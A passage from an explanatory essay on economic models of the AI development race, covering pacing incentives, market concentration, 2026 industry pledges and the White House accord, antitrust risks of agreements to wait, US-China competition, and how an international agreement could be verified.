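Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This resembles the race driven by fear of missing out. The threat of a future race can prevent it if each firm paces itself as long as the other does, and races forever if the other speeds up.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety knowledge advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two boundaries in the table would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

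Cooperation is harder if the firms are already far beyond the safe level. With a yearly risk of 7 percent and future profits discounted at 20 percent a year, the formulas imply that two equally advanced firms would accept a joint pause of up to about 14 months. If safety knowledge took longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing.

In the model, both firms know the risk and agree about it. If Birch put the yearly risk at 3 percent, it would have no reason to slow down, even if Alder was sure it was 8 percent. The firms also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that cooperation would be easier if the firms counted some of the harm to everyone else.

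### What if rivals can't see each other's newest models?

So far, each firm can see immediately how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays inside the firm for a fixed time before it brings profit or danger, and that the rival learns of it only on release. A firm can now cheat for that long before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gained.

The next table applies their formula to the same example, with future profits discounted at 20 percent a year.

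| Yearly risk beyond the safe level | Longest internal stage at which pacing can last |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 7% | 3.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

These periods are long because profits in the example change slowly. If profits, discounting and danger all changed five times as fast, an 8-month period would shrink to about 7 weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm could do this by letting an outside organisation such as METR place an evaluator inside the company. The evaluator would have to tell rivals whether the firm was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how its models work.

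### Would fewer rivals wait longer?

Qi finds that the first release comes earlier as the number of firms grows. In this version of the model, the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market and the others divide the remaining 30 percent. Adding firms therefore makes being late worse, because each follower gets a smaller share, while the reward for being first stays the same. If the first mover's share instead stayed at 7/3 times each follower's, the same calculation would give a release date of 0.38 for any number of firms.

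Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), is close to Tan's: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race.

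An earlier model by one of the same economists gives a different answer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but also make a catastrophe more likely, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer. A developer that is more careful than the others therefore falls behind without making the world safer. All developers end up equally careful, at a level set by the one that most wants to win.

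Polborn finds that a single developer is the most careful and that two rivals can be the most reckless. With more rivals, each has a smaller chance of winning, so each gains less from loosening the restrictions slightly. However, the paper's formula implies that two is the worst number only if the value of winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe. The table compares this result with Qi's. The last two columns show the strength of the incentive to loosen restrictions, with the incentive for two firms set to 100.

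| Number of firms | First release in Qi's example | Incentive if winning is worth half the cost of a catastrophe | Incentive if winning is worth five times that cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.38 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 95 | 117 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 83 | 117 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 73 | 112 |

In all three models, one developer is more careful than two. The models differ on the effect of adding a third or fourth, and none has been tested on data about AI firms. One firm's restraint doesn't help in Polborn's model unless the most reckless developer also holds back, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too.

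Merging developers to slow the race would have drawbacks. If each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, a single firm has a 45 percent chance of producing a safe one. Two firms have a 70 percent chance of producing at least one safe system if the risks are independent, but only a 50 percent chance if their systems are very similar (c = 0.8). A single developer could also charge higher prices. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that concentrated market power affects how well the government can guide AI development. With only a few firms, officials can monitor the industry more easily but have more difficulty overruling any one firm.

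Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the danger, including a cautious public developer. They also find that limiting firms' resources can make AGI less safe in a market with few firms, because developers with more resources can work on safety as well as speed.

### Making it less valuable to be first

Governments could reduce the first mover's share, k, without changing the number of firms. In the base example, both firms are certain to rush if k is above 75 percent. If k is between about 62 and 75 percent, they may rush out of fear. Below that range, both wait.

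Data portability is a customer's right to take their data to another provider. European privacy law already gives people a right to receive the personal data they have supplied in machine-readable form. A similar right covering chat histories, saved instructions and custom settings would make it easier to switch providers. This right would help less if a company had spent a month fitting a model into its own software. Common technical interfaces would help that company more, because it could replace the model without rebuilding the software around it.

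Access to computing matters because a developer that releases late can't win customers back if it lacks the chips to serve them. But cheap computing can also attract more developers, which in Qi's model makes the first release earlier.

Open-weight models reduce k by giving customers a cheap alternative. Qi considers a slower developer that gives its weights away. The developer earns nothing directly from doing this, but it weakens the leader's hold on the market, which can be profitable for a company with other products to sell. Qi uses this to explain why Meta published its Llama models. However, the leader expects the free competitor and releases earlier to earn what it can first, so the effect on welfare is uncertain.

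Nobody can recall published weights, so one developer outside an agreement could permanently end everyone's wait by publishing an equally capable model. Open weights divided the industry in the summer of 2026. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open-weight models but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

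### What companies and governments promised in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,386 by mid-September.

The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories also did not promise to delay anything.

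The attack on Hugging Face had already changed attitudes toward slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Altman pledged to match it.

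Those evaluators could make cheating easier to see, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But the companies publicly supported a slower pace without setting a common speed, release date or penalty. In Qi's terms, their support was cheap talk, and a company could release its next model on schedule without breaking its word.

The White House accord, signed on 29 September, has more definite deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines apply only to oversight, so a company could meet all of them without delaying a model's release.

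Reuters reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November, but the announcement did not commit either of them to delay a system. An incident channel could help with a later agreement, because each side would learn more about what the other's systems can do.

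Anthropic then delayed some work on its own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, which announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next flagship model in January instead of November. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to strengthen the model's safeguards. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, while smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

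A leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks. If the six-week postponement delays the release by the full six weeks, Anthropic will have given up something valuable without a matching promise from its rivals. It could still recover some of the time by training faster in January or shortening later tests.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use, and before release. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A limit on capability would still let companies reach it as fast as they liked, and someone would have to find a reliable way to measure capability.

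### Could an agreement to wait be illegal?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or reduce output, courts usually condemn the agreement without examining its benefits. They judge most other agreements by their overall effect on competition, under a test called the rule of reason.

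On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They treat the essay as an offer and public replies from the other companies' leaders, including Musk's "Dario is right", as acceptance (Legal 500, *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)*, 2026).

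The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement, because the public replies were vague and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. But a vague agreement does little to change release dates, and a more precise one that did would be easier to attack in court.

Safety might not be a defence if rivals are accused of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to wait. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and said that only Congress could decide that competition was harmful. Rivals might also use a joint timetable to delay something that would benefit the public. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay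 equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled the case.

The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks antitrust law allows companies to test models together and share information about threats, Legal 500 reports. Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, agree that companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety. But Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation, because rivals that agree to produce less come close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

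Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make such talks possible. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would not be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. Congress would also have to protect the companies from those lawsuits. The White House accord gives the companies no immunity.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. An exemption for agreements on release dates could work the same way. It might cover only delays that address a specific danger, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire unless officials renewed it. New companies would need the right to join on equal terms, or the largest developers could use the agreement to hold back smaller ones.

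### The fear of losing to China

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but think it would be worse if China got ahead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful to me". On this view, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither would keep an agreement.

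*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. If so, a country must also consider how its own restraint would affect its opponent's choice.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether countries can agree to wait. Suppose the United States would lose 100 if China overtook it and 300 if there were a disaster. If the United States races, China races too.

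| What happens | Chance that China overtakes | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the United States |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both race | 20% | 15% | 65 |
| Only the United States slows down | 40% | 10% | 70 |
| Both slow down | 20% | 5% | 35 |

Slowing down alone is slightly worse than racing, but slowing down is better if it has more than about a 14 percent chance of leading China to do the same. If the loss from being overtaken were 300 instead of 100, the chance would have to be above 60 percent.

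The harm from being overtaken depends on how long the new leader could stay ahead. RAND has a framework for examining when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one, and warns that governments may overreact to leads that will soon disappear or fail to notice when an early advantage becomes permanent. American developers often overtake one another, but a lead between countries could last longer, because export controls or a shortage of chips could hold a whole country back.

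Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading companies from competition, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* acknowledges. This objection applies even if China would keep an agreement.

### Would a national rule only move the release abroad?

A country can delay a system at home while the developer releases it everywhere else. Economists call this leakage. Companies have already launched several AI products in the European Union months later than in the United States.

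| Product | First US launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

These cases show that a developer can easily leave out one region. All three launches came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they are not evidence that safety rules for frontier models cause delays. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time, five days after those duties began. The companies may also have exaggerated the law's role to pressure European regulators.

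A local delay can still protect people from harm that happens where they use the product. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a delay in Europe protects Europeans from that advice and lets their regulators learn from what happens to Americans. This is free-riding, as when Birch waits for Alder to take the first risk. A local delay does much less against hacking, because a criminal can use a model in one country to attack a hospital in another.

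Developers normally train a model once for the whole world, so rules about training are harder to avoid by leaving out one market. If the European Union required a safety assessment before training as a condition of sale, a company that wanted European customers would have to complete one before it trained its model. It could train a separate model for other markets, but that would be expensive. A government with a small market has less influence, because a developer may choose to give up those customers.

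### What would an international agreement have to verify?

A treaty that only set release dates would be easy to check because model releases are public, but each country could keep developing more powerful models in secret and using them internally. To prevent that, inspectors would have to know where the large data centres are, how many advanced chips they contain and whether those chips are training a new model. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models to test their capabilities.

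Inspectors would have to find a violation before the cheating country had gained too much from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, aims to detect within one month any diversion of nuclear material that a country could quickly turn into a bomb. If AI inspections took place every three months, a violation could go undetected for longer than a leading model usually stays ahead.

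*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND on the race between the United States and China, points to the limits of traditional arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is harder to monitor because software is easy to copy and the same chips can be used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model.

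No court could fine a country for cheating on an agreement to wait, but the other side could restrict trade or start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh cite stronger proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues and the AI Futures Project, which describe how the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

Severe punishments make false alarms dangerous. If inspectors had a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false report within three years would be 52 percent. An agreement that ended permanently after the first report would probably not last. A workable agreement would need to allow time for a second inspection and punish a first offence less severely.

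Tan finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side may be close to AGI, less stable. A country that learns from an inspection how close its rival is could then decide to abandon the agreement and try to finish first.
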